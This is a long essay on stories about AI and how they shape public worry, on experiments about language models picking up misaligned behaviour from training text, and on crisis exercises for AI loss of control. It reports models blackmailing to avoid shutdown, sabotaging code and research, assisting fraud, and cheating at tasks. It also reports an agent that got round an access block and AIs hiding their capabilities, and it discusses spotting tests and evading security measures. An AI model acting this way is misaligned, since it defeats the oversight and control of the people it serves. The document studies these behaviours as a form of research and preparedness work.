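Revolt and escape make good stories because they have a villain who wants something. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) reviews explanations of why people find such stories natural. According to one theory, evolution left humans too ready to detect agents, since mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than failing to notice a real one. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer argues that human-like pictures of non-human things spread because they are easy to remember and pass on. Neither explanation depends on how likely a revolt is.

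Stories can also be about people misusing AI, but they focus on the human villain. In a thriller about terrorists who use AI to design a virus, the writer could replace the AI with a stolen notebook and keep most of the scenes. Viewers might come away more worried about terrorists without thinking about who should have access to the AI.

Failures that arise from interactions among many systems are harder to film. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Automated trading programs made the fall worse by reacting to one another. None of them rebelled, and someone watching any one of them might have seen nothing wrong. A film about the crash would have to invent a villain or use many graphs to show how the programs interacted.

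Gradual loss of human influence has hardly any plot. Suppose a city's planning department lets an AI draft its reports, then rank applications, then reject the weakest ones. After ten years, the last planner who could do the work alone retires. A novel about her might be good, but it would have no scene in which someone should have shut the AI down.

Experts have noticed a similar imbalance. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who said that the dominant stories present AI as either a threat or a cure for everything. Calmer stories attract less attention and less advertising money. However, the interviews record opinions and don't count actual stories. The scholars also mostly wanted more about fairness and ordinary uses, such as logistics, care for the elderly and tracking bird migration, rather than different disasters.

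Whether a film exists about a danger doesn't determine how serious the danger is. The town's three disasters were assumed to be equally bad. If people could never recover from losing control of AI, that risk would justify much more spending than its probability alone suggests. In that case, public fascination with Skynet might be pushing spending in the right direction.

Anyone who says that films have distorted society's priorities has to take a position on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Experts disagree about both. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two of the guests were the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is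 impossible. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about its rate of improvement and the chance of recovery.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics who say that talk of AI doom distracts from real problems assume that people have a limited supply of concern. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British.

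Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

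People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment they rated it as slightly more capable, by 0.18 points. People in every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

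One exception came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses at once, this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = .051). The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about present harms.

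These experiments are weaker evidence about films, which last longer and which people remember for years. They also provide little evidence about institutions. Participants could rate every danger highly because raising one rating didn't require lowering another, but a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to look for signs of an AI takeover and also have them check hiring software for discrimination. Hoes was careful on this point when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

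Airtime is limited, as is the number of inspectors. Koçak and colleagues found 209 conclusions about existential risk on the podcast, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. Existential risk therefore accounted for about half of these conclusions, but it didn't drive out the other two subjects. We can't tell from these figures what the guests would have talked about if nobody had mentioned extinction.

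*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that concern about one AI danger usually adds to concern about others. This is the case in which the frightened town raises its budget. It is plausible for AI, because a government that sets up an institute to study catastrophic risks also gains staff who can test ordinary products. To check this, researchers would need to track budgets and staff time. If a regulator's work on discrimination shrank after a surge of publicity about extinction, while similar regulators elsewhere carried on as before, the critics would have a strong case.

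### Planning for all hazards

Emergency planners use all-hazards planning to deal with the problem of preparing for the wrong disaster. They prepare for the needs most emergencies share, such as warning and evacuating people, treating the injured and knowing who is in charge, and add special plans only where a particular danger requires them. If they do this well, it matters less which disaster people expected.

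The best-known example that uses fiction is a blog post on how to survive a zombie apocalypse, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, published in May 2011. The advice was to store water, food and medicines, choose a place for the family to meet, and plan a way out of town. The CDC said that someone equipped for zombies would also be ready for a hurricane or a pandemic. So many people visited the page that the blog crashed.

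The zombie post's popularity doesn't show that anyone stored water. Readers may have enjoyed it as a joke and done nothing. A fair test would give some people the post and others a serious leaflet, then check a few weeks later how many in each group had stored water.

Even if the joke made each reader less likely to prepare, the campaign could still have done more good than a serious one because it reached so many people. To use invented numbers, a serious leaflet that persuades 100 of its 1,000 readers to prepare does less good than a zombie post that persuades 2 per cent of a million, or 20,000 people. Zombies also have a clear advantage over Skynet as a teaching device, because nobody thinks they are real. A reader won't buy special equipment for zombies, but a government might well spend money on a danger that exists only in *The Terminator*.

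All-hazards planning for AI would mean preparing for what most failures have in common. Companies would keep records of what their systems did, staff would know whom to call at night, and hospitals and banks could work for a while without AI.

The ability to shut a system down is useful in fewer kinds of disaster than it seems. It would help against an escaping AI if somebody noticed in time. It would help against criminals using a company's own service, but not against criminals running a downloaded model on their own computers. In a failure among many systems, shutting one down could make things worse if others depended on it, so companies would also need a way to reach each other quickly.

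All-hazards planning would help the planning department least, because such plans start with an alarm and a gradual loss of influence never sets one off. By the time anyone wanted to switch the AI off, the department might no longer be able to manage without it. One precaution that would take little time is for the planners to handle a few applications by hand every month to check that they still can.

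## AI systems that learn from stories about AI

A film about a volcano may lead a town to waste its budget, but it can't make the volcano erupt. A story about AI could help to cause the disaster it warns about if an AI system picks up some of its behaviour from the story. Companies build chatbots and AI agents on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of existing text. Those collections include stories about machines that turn on people. Such stories might also contribute to a disaster by making people fatalistic, but their effect on a model wouldn't depend on people reading them.

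Language models are trained partly on fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's count in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Probably few of those novels were about killer machines, though, and models also learn from a vast number of web pages.

Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as settled that stories about what AI might be shape what it becomes. Researchers are less sure. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, a 2025 essay by the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, set out the worry that training data about misaligned AI, meaning AI that goes against its developers' intentions, could make models misaligned. It also asked for experiments. Turner later told Transformer, for its article *Why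 AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

### From a story to a model's behaviour

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains how this could happen. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model after each attempt. To predict HAL's next line well in the scene where he refuses to open the doors, the model has to capture how a character like HAL would act. Anthropic calls the characters that a model can simulate "personas."

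Engineers then give the model a text laid out as a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, and the model predicts what the assistant would say next. What it learned about AI characters could affect this prediction, because the speaker is an AI. During post-training, the next stage, the company reinforces helpful answers and discourages harmful ones. Anthropic thinks this refines the assistant persona without replacing it. So in a situation that post-training didn't cover, the model might do what AI characters usually do.

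The model is therefore closer to rehearsing than a cinema audience is, because it produces the lines of HAL and countless other characters itself and is corrected on them. It has no role of its own at that stage, but its developers later give it one by telling it that it is an AI.

Transformer describes a simple demonstration in which researchers trained a model on statements, for example that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. Something similar seems to have happened to a commercial product. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from published transcripts of the company's own research, which weren't fiction.

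### An experiment with 40,000 novels' worth of text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the first controlled study of the effect. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied what the text contained about AI. They removed documents that mentioned AI for one model, and for others added AI-written documents in which an AI in a risky situation behaves well or badly. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the text, roughly the length of 40,000 novels, and included mock research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film summaries.

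Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of dilemmas, each with two possible answers. One dilemma, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asks the AI to design its successor. The misaligned answer is to make the successor loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from the people checking it.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The added documents covered the situations in the "matched" questions but not those in the "new" ones. "Late" means the documents appeared only in roughly the last tenth of training before post-training.

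| Training text | Matched questions, before post-training | New questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added late | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added late | 6% | 4% | 14% |

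A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so 45 per cent shows little leaning either way. Adding documents about bad AI throughout training raised that figure only to 51 per cent and made no difference on the new questions. Similar documents had a much clearer effect when they were added late in training. Documents about good AI had the largest effect, which carried over to the new questions.

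Before post-training, the model given documents about bad AI late in training was 22 points worse than the ordinary model, and afterwards it was less than 10 points worse. The model trained on such documents throughout ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to suppress, but they have no firm explanation. If they are right, including stories about dangerous AI in the training text could even help.

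The experiment is better evidence about the effects of writing on AI in general than about the effects of fiction. The filter removed technical articles about neural networks along with anything that named HAL 9000 or Skynet, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing text about the films. Tice and colleagues also tried adding only fiction about admirable AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. This worked far less well than adding documents written around the dilemmas. They think this may be because much of a story is plot and scenery, and because these stories seldom involved such high stakes. Stories about evil AI might have a similarly weak effect, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

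They also trained each model only once. The models were too small to work as agents, and choosing between two answers is much easier than deceiving an engineer over several weeks. The post-training was simpler than what large companies use and left out reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. The good documents also did not protect against a known problem in which training a model to behave badly in one area, for example by giving bad medical advice, makes it misbehave much more widely.

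A direct test of fiction's effect would remove only stories about hostile AI from the training text and leave the news and research in place. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models at about $35,000, so a university could afford to run this test.

### Anthropic's well-behaved characters

Anthropic began studying the question because its own models had misbehaved. In 2025, the company reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

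In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's blackmail resulted mostly from a gap in its post-training, rather than from post-training that accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which it had no tools to use. The researchers think Claude therefore treated the blackmail scenario as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, since a different name might make Claude less likely to act as the character Anthropic had trained.

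Anthropic's researchers say that Claude "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction, but they didn't test this by removing science fiction from the training data. The company's public statements were firmer. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, an Ars Technica article from May 2026, quotes the company as saying that the behaviour came primarily from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

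In an earlier experiment described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude first had to judge whether it was in a test, and it misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. This seems to count against the idea that Claude was playing out a story. But HAL doesn't know that he is in a film, so a model imitating him might also treat the situation as real.

Stories helped to reduce the blackmail, whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. After some general chat training, it misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained without the stories, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A much larger set of stories and other documents about the constitution cut the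 blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

In another comparison, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to a set of such documents, and misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly and narrated its thoughts. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on calm mattered or whether any stories about kind machines would have worked as well.

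Fiction may not be the most efficient remedy. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used just 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises someone facing an ethical dilemma, and misbehaviour fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. The starting points differed, so this result isn't directly comparable with the one for fiction.

The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was unlikely to undo them. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Passing the blackmail test also doesn't make a model safe in general. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in other scenarios.

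### Whether rewards matter more than stories

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* gives the sceptical view. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument is serious. Claude's training data includes many stories about murderous robots, yet Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be. AI Futures Project expects training on hard problems to have a growing influence, because it rewards success and so may teach models to treat rules as obstacles. It mentions an agent at the software company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a program to get around the block.

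AI Futures Project also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats at its tasks. Claude then cheated more. Every kind of later training that dealt with its behaviour sharply reduced the cheating, but a slight increase remained in one case.

More recent experiments support the sceptics. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a fair-minded charter. They then showed it 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. With just 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though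 it still endorsed the charter in conversation. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers gave a model about 56,000 documents presenting cheating in training as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would stop any cheating it learned from spreading into wider misbehaviour, but it didn't.

These experiments used documents meant to improve behaviour, so they weaken the case for making AI safe by writing positive stories about it. They also make it seem less likely that *The Terminator* could override a company's later training. The Hugging Face break-in fits the sceptical view too, since the agents seem to have been trying to get a passing mark.

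Still, the sceptics' best evidence concerns situations that later training covers. Kutasov and colleagues worry about situations it misses, and the first serious loss of control could easily happen in one of those. AI Futures Project would reply that a model will also carry its habit of pursuing success into new situations. Both sides could be right, since a model with a strong drive to finish its task might take its methods from fiction.

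### The writer's dilemma

Suppose a novelist writes a realistic book about an AI that behaves well whenever it detects a test. An engineer who reads it might design a better test. But a company might also train its next model on the book, and the same details could help that model detect tests. Including fewer details would make the book safer, but also less useful to the engineer.

One book is unlikely to make much difference, as AI Futures Project points out, because models learn from almost everything ever written. Tice and colleagues added training text tens of thousands of times longer than a novel. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, though, because reviews, jokes and news articles repeat it. It is also too late to ask writers to stop writing about bad AI. A reader commenting on Turner's essay observed that training text free of bad AI has been impossible since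 *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out.

AI companies are in a better position to act because they choose what their models learn from, and can leave the novel out of the training text while people go on reading it. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, however, filtering did less than adding good examples, and combining the two brought the rate after post-training only from 9 per cent to 7. Filters also discard useful material, and this one removed an article about the ethics of military AI because it mentioned a robot that finds land mines. The case for filtering is stronger for texts that explain how researchers catch misbehaving models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told Transformer that a model that had not been trained on these texts would have to work out how to get around security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed it.

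Instead of filtering out stories about bad AI, companies could label stories as showing good or bad AI, so that a model learns about HAL without learning to imitate him. Transformer reports that labelling only some stories might work, because the model could recognise the same types in unlabelled ones, whereas a filter has to catch roughly 90 per cent of the bad examples.

Studying only stories about AI might miss much of fiction's influence on AI systems. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, 100 of which showed a helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user was rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. In other experiments, models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive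 ones. If that also holds for fictional machines, the courteous HAL would influence models more than the Terminator would. However, the researchers used these stories after the models' main training, when a small amount of text can have a large effect.

A writer who wants to warn people without setting models a bad example could blame the failure on humans, as *Colossus* partly does by having them build the machine without an off switch. The AI in such a story could notice a chance to deceive its makers and decline it, as the AIs often do in the good documents that Tice and colleagues used. An engineer could still learn from the story which safeguard was missing.

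## Exercises and commissioned fiction designed to prepare for AI failures

An engineer can learn from a story which safeguard was missing and still make the wrong decision when an alert arrives. OpenAI's on-call staff made the wrong decision about an alert about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and practice might have helped them. Research institutes, governments and game designers now run exercises on AI crises, and some armed forces and campaigners pay for fiction with a similar aim. But most players in the exercises play presidents and ministers, while the people on call would usually have the first chance to stop a failure.

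### What a real rehearsal would contain

Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that very little research deals with what to do once an AI system is out of control. He proposes a framework for containing the system and neutralising the threat, and for strengthening infrastructure and institutions beforehand to limit the damage. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also see a need for emergency protocols. A rehearsal would let people practise such protocols and see where the protocols fail.

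The easiest version to run could take place inside an AI company. Managers would plant worrying evidence in a test's records, such as notes AI agents had left for one another, and see whether staff noticed and how long they took to pause the test. Many companies already send their staff fake scam emails for much the same reason. The managers would have to plant harmless oddities too, or staff could pass by pausing every test.

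A larger exercise would also involve people outside the company, each practising the job they would have in a real crisis.

| Who takes part | What they would practise | How a mistake would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Spotting the fault, pausing the system, waking the right person | The organisers planted the fault and know the answer |
| Regulators | Getting facts from the company, ordering a shutdown | Lawyers check whether the order would be valid |
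| Operators of networks, hospitals and banks | Cutting off a data centre, working without AI for a day | A backup fails to start, or patients wait too long |
| The public | Checking that a warning is genuine, doing without some services | Organisers count how many people followed the instructions |

No exercise held so far seems to have included all four groups.

### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented AI game grew out of a survey by Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) concluded that there was an unmet need for realistic role-playing games about AI, and Avin then designed one with colleagues at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* explains that the designers wanted decision-makers to test their assumptions about how AI might develop, and lists five versions, including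 an online role-play and an educational board game.

According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game typically has four teams, which represent AI companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. On each turn, a team chooses which AI capabilities to research and which other actions to take, such as offering a treaty or spying on a rival. Facilitators decide the results, and the next turn starts from there. A full game takes several hours.

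*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects observations from facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. A race generally develops between the companies in the game, which emphasise safety to governments but often give it less priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. The facilitators know the game well, but they are not neutral witnesses, because their rulings determine how it goes. Somebody would have to follow the players back to their jobs to find out whether they learned anything useful.

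A civil servant who plays the head of an AI company may learn how a chief executive could sincerely promise safety and cut the safety budget a few days later. She may then ask real companies better questions. This isn't strictly rehearsal, because she will never hold that post. Oatley hopes that novels also teach people to see things from another person's position. The game's advantage over a novel is that she makes the choices herself and other players react to them.

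### Playing the machine

Kokotajlo and his colleagues run an exercise in which players act out a scenario like *AI 2027*, playing governments, AI companies, AI safety researchers and the AI itself, which may have more than one player. A session can last six hours or more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in one session. His *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes 30-minute rounds, each representing a few months, in which his character became steadily more capable, including at training even more powerful systems. His first instruction was to roll some dice. In some sessions, the person playing the AI draws its goals at random, so it may be loyal, hostile or a mixture of the two.

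In one game, the AI was on the humans' side, but the people playing the humans didn't know that. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was hiding its abilities, which horrified them. The person playing the AI explained afterwards that he had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. In another game, hostile AIs chose not to build smarter successors because they doubted they could control them. Games like these let players practise deciding how to respond to an AI whose aims they can't see. Viewers of *The Terminator* don't get this practice because the film reveals Skynet's aims.

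But a person is still playing the AI. Adler admits that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have made better plans. He could also give his character only motives he could think of, which is also a problem with HAL. The exercise is probably better practice for dealing with the other people in a crisis than with the AI.

### A robot insurgency in two hours

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the American government could detect and respond to sudden threats from AI, and included loss of control among its three scenarios. Since then, several organisations have let officials practise responding to such threats. RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government, says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that could do any intellectual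 task at least as well as a person.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these games, which RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were policy analysts. They played members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator chaired the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and required no preparation from the players.

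In the first turn, the committee learns that a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. The players question an expert, discuss their aims and options, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they don't communicate. The players advise the president again, and the facilitator asks them to look back at their first answers.

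Players in every run struggled most with the question of who was responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but needed China's help to lock down networks within days if an AI was. They looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could shut them down. Their ideas for fighting the AI ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

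The puzzle about the attacker in Robot Insurgency turned out to be realistic, because Hugging Face faced a similar one in July 2026. But in the real case nobody died, and OpenAI's staff had the best chances to prevent the attack. Robot Insurgency has no roles for AI company staff, and its story begins after their chance to prevent the attack has passed.

As a rehearsal, the game also gives players little feedback on whether their decisions would work. When a player says "isolate the data centre", nobody contacts a real one to find out whether its operators would obey. Smith and colleagues designed the game mainly to discover what officials would want in a crisis, and it produced a long list, including backup systems for finance and food, communications an AI couldn't corrupt, and a back channel to Beijing. They plan further runs in which players already have some of these things, such as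 a quick way to trace an attack. Those runs would be a good test of the list, because an item that doesn't change players' decisions may not be worth funding.

### Other official exercises

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held an exercise in Washington about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Players represented the CIA, the State Department, China and others. They began with ambiguous intelligence about the company, then faced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes participant Peter Huang, who complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for the situation. He doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every contingency, though all-hazards planning wouldn't require one.

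An exercise that exposes a missing plan is useful if someone then writes the plan. This happened after a simpler exercise in June 2024, the American government's first with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia working through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, according to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA later held a second exercise and published a playbook on how companies and officials should share information about such incidents. An ordinary security incident is much easier to plan for than a machine that resists its operators, but later exercises could test the playbook.

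Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios in spring 2025 with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments assess the most challenging scenarios immediately, but calls its findings preliminary.

Network operators and hospitals may benefit more from a less ambitious exercise. GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series* advertised a free three-hour online session for 24 June 2026 on how organisations could keep operating when their AI fails. Participants would look for weak points in their own work and test the lowest level of service they could accept, though they would learn even more by switching the AI off for an hour. The session meets more of the conditions for a rehearsal than Robot Insurgency does, because participants play themselves in an event that could easily happen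 next year.

Outsiders know little about any such drills inside AI companies. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would be easy to practise.

### What Avin thinks fiction does badly

Avin compares novels and films with games, expert surveys, forecasts and other ways of exploring AI's future. He values fiction because its imagination is unrestrained and almost anyone can write it, but he sees four problems. Writers have to entertain. They tend to give AI a body, which distracts from algorithms and networks. A few popular works, by a narrow range of authors, get most of the attention. Audiences and critics rarely hold authors responsible for misleading people about the future.

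Role-playing games let experts and others explore a future together, and a player who finds the story unrealistic can say so. But Avin warns that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail a game, and that a good game needs a skilled facilitator and real experts present. He also thinks commercial role-playing games about robot revolts can have the same faults as films. Video games fall somewhere between role-playing games and films. In *Universal Paperclips*, for example, the player is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and discovers how much damage pursuing a harmless-sounding goal can do.

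Avin went on to help design a game, so he has a stake in how games compare with fiction, and his last complaint about fiction applies to games too. If Intelligence Rising gave officials a false idea of how AI companies behave, nobody would hold its designers responsible. A facilitator, like a novelist, can make an off switch work just by saying that it does. Games make it easier for players to object, but nobody will object if nobody in the room knows how the real switch works.

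### Fiction written to order

Some sponsors have tried to solve the problems Avin identified by telling writers what to write about and giving them experts to consult. In 2019, France's Defence Innovation Agency announced that it would recruit science-fiction writers to imagine threats the army might miss. The resulting group, Red Team Défense, had about ten writers and artists. Until 2023, they worked with scientists and military officers to imagine conflicts set between 2030 and 2060. In one scenario, a nation of pirates threatens the French spaceport in Guiana. In another, people live in separate digital realities, which makes it much harder for soldiers to evacuate them in an emergency. The ministry published some scenarios and kept others secret.

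A military red team plays the enemy to help its own side find weaknesses. The French writers did this by writing stories. Officers who then worked out a response to the pirates were doing something like a tabletop exercise, while members of the public who bought the stories only read them. The ministry doesn't appear to have published any test of whether the officers planned better as a result.

The American writers P. W. Singer and August Cole write what they call "useful fiction". Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) describes a war in which China cripples American aircraft through microchips it has tampered with, so the navy has to bring back old ships. The book has hundreds of endnotes, and Singer and Cole limited themselves to technology that already existed or was in development. In *Burn-In* (2020), an FBI agent works with a robot to catch a man who turns automated systems against Washington.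 Singer and Cole also write stories for military clients and teach officers to write their own. They hope that busy people who would never finish a report will finish a story and remember the danger it describes.

*Ghost Fleet* addresses Avin's complaint about accountability better than most fiction does, because readers can look up its endnotes. It also gives readers something to act on, since an official can ask where an aircraft's chips come from. But the evidence that useful fiction works is mostly about who read and praised it. The Pentagon later named a programme of uncrewed ships Ghost Fleet Overlord, which suggests the novel was popular but not that it improved anyone's judgement. A proper test would have half of a group of officers read a story and the other half read a report with the same facts, then have all of them play the same wargame.

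The Future of Life Institute has sponsored fiction for a different reason. It wanted the public to imagine futures without the Terminator. As Hilden describes, its Worldbuilding Competition asked teams to invent worlds with friendly AI, such as one in which AI distributes goods fairly. The institute also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television. The winning script is set in a town where AI serves everybody equally, and the first murder in a generation shakes people's confidence. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, said, "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine", and added that the same goes for good futures.

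These contests don't specify a disaster, so they don't meet even the first condition for a rehearsal, but they could still help in other ways. Witte's theory suggests that frightened people need to believe in a remedy. A script could offer one only if something goes wrong in it, as when a town notices a faulty AI and fixes it. Hilden reports what the sponsors hoped for but doesn't report any measurement of what audiences learned. The institute was also preparing maps of how AI might develop and where decisions could change its course, for writers to turn into stories. These may be more useful than the utopias, because popular films about AI usually leave such decisions out.

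### Designers choose the disaster

An exercise's designers choose which disaster it contains, and that choice affects what players learn. Players learn little from seeing companies race in a game about an AI race. One player took part in two versions of the *AI 2027* exercise. The humans won easily when a cautious American government led an agreement to pause AI, but the AIs won easily when a cautious China had to take the lead. This is only one game of each version, but an official who played just the first would have come away far too optimistic.

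Designers can reply that players often do things the rules don't require. In Intelligence Rising, for example, companies mislead governments about safety even though nothing obliges them to. Designers can also vary the disaster, as RAND does. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a game in which the danger is biological. But a crisis committee isn't much use for practising on a gradual loss of human influence, because nobody would convene one. In a better game for that, several years would pass between turns while players handed over more of their work to AI, and then they would have to do the work themselves.

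### Players learn the game

Players may also get better at the exercise without getting better at handling a crisis. Anyone who has read RAND's report starts the game knowing who attacked Los Angeles. People who play Intelligence Rising several times may learn what its facilitators reward, and a facilitator who believes in treaties could unintentionally make them succeed in the game. People who sign up for an AI exercise also expect the AI to cause trouble, unlike an engineer on an ordinary night shift.

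Surprise drills and false alarms would help with the last problem, as would changing the story between sessions. The best way to test whether the learning transfers is to compare people who have played one team's game with newcomers in a game by different designers. If the experienced players do better, they have probably learned more than the first team's rules. Researchers could also copy the Manchester survey by asking people who dealt with the Hugging Face break-in whether they had been through an exercise, and what they did differently because of it.

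### Who has nothing to do

Most people may have no part to play in an AI crisis. Two of the RAND groups couldn't agree on what the public should do. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous robots. Others pointed out that vigilantes might smash machines the country needed to end the crisis. Both groups wanted a plan for talking to the public, but under such a plan people would again be an audience rather than participants.

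*Rehearsing the Future* presents a free exercise that one person can play on a computer, with the aim of opening up a tool that used to belong to armies and policy elites. The aim is good, but a nurse who spends an evening making decisions for a government is practising somebody else's job. The exercise might make her a better-informed voter, which matters because voters can influence AI policy only before a crisis. If an AI took over within days, no exercise would enable her to do anything about it.

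In slower or smaller failures, she would have plenty to do. Her hospital's AI might give bad advice for a week before anyone traced the fault, and she would have to decide whether to trust it, whom to tell and how to manage without it. A town could rehearse managing without AI by switching it off for a morning in its clinic, bus company and benefits office, with advance warning and a doctor standing by, and counting how many people still got what they came for.
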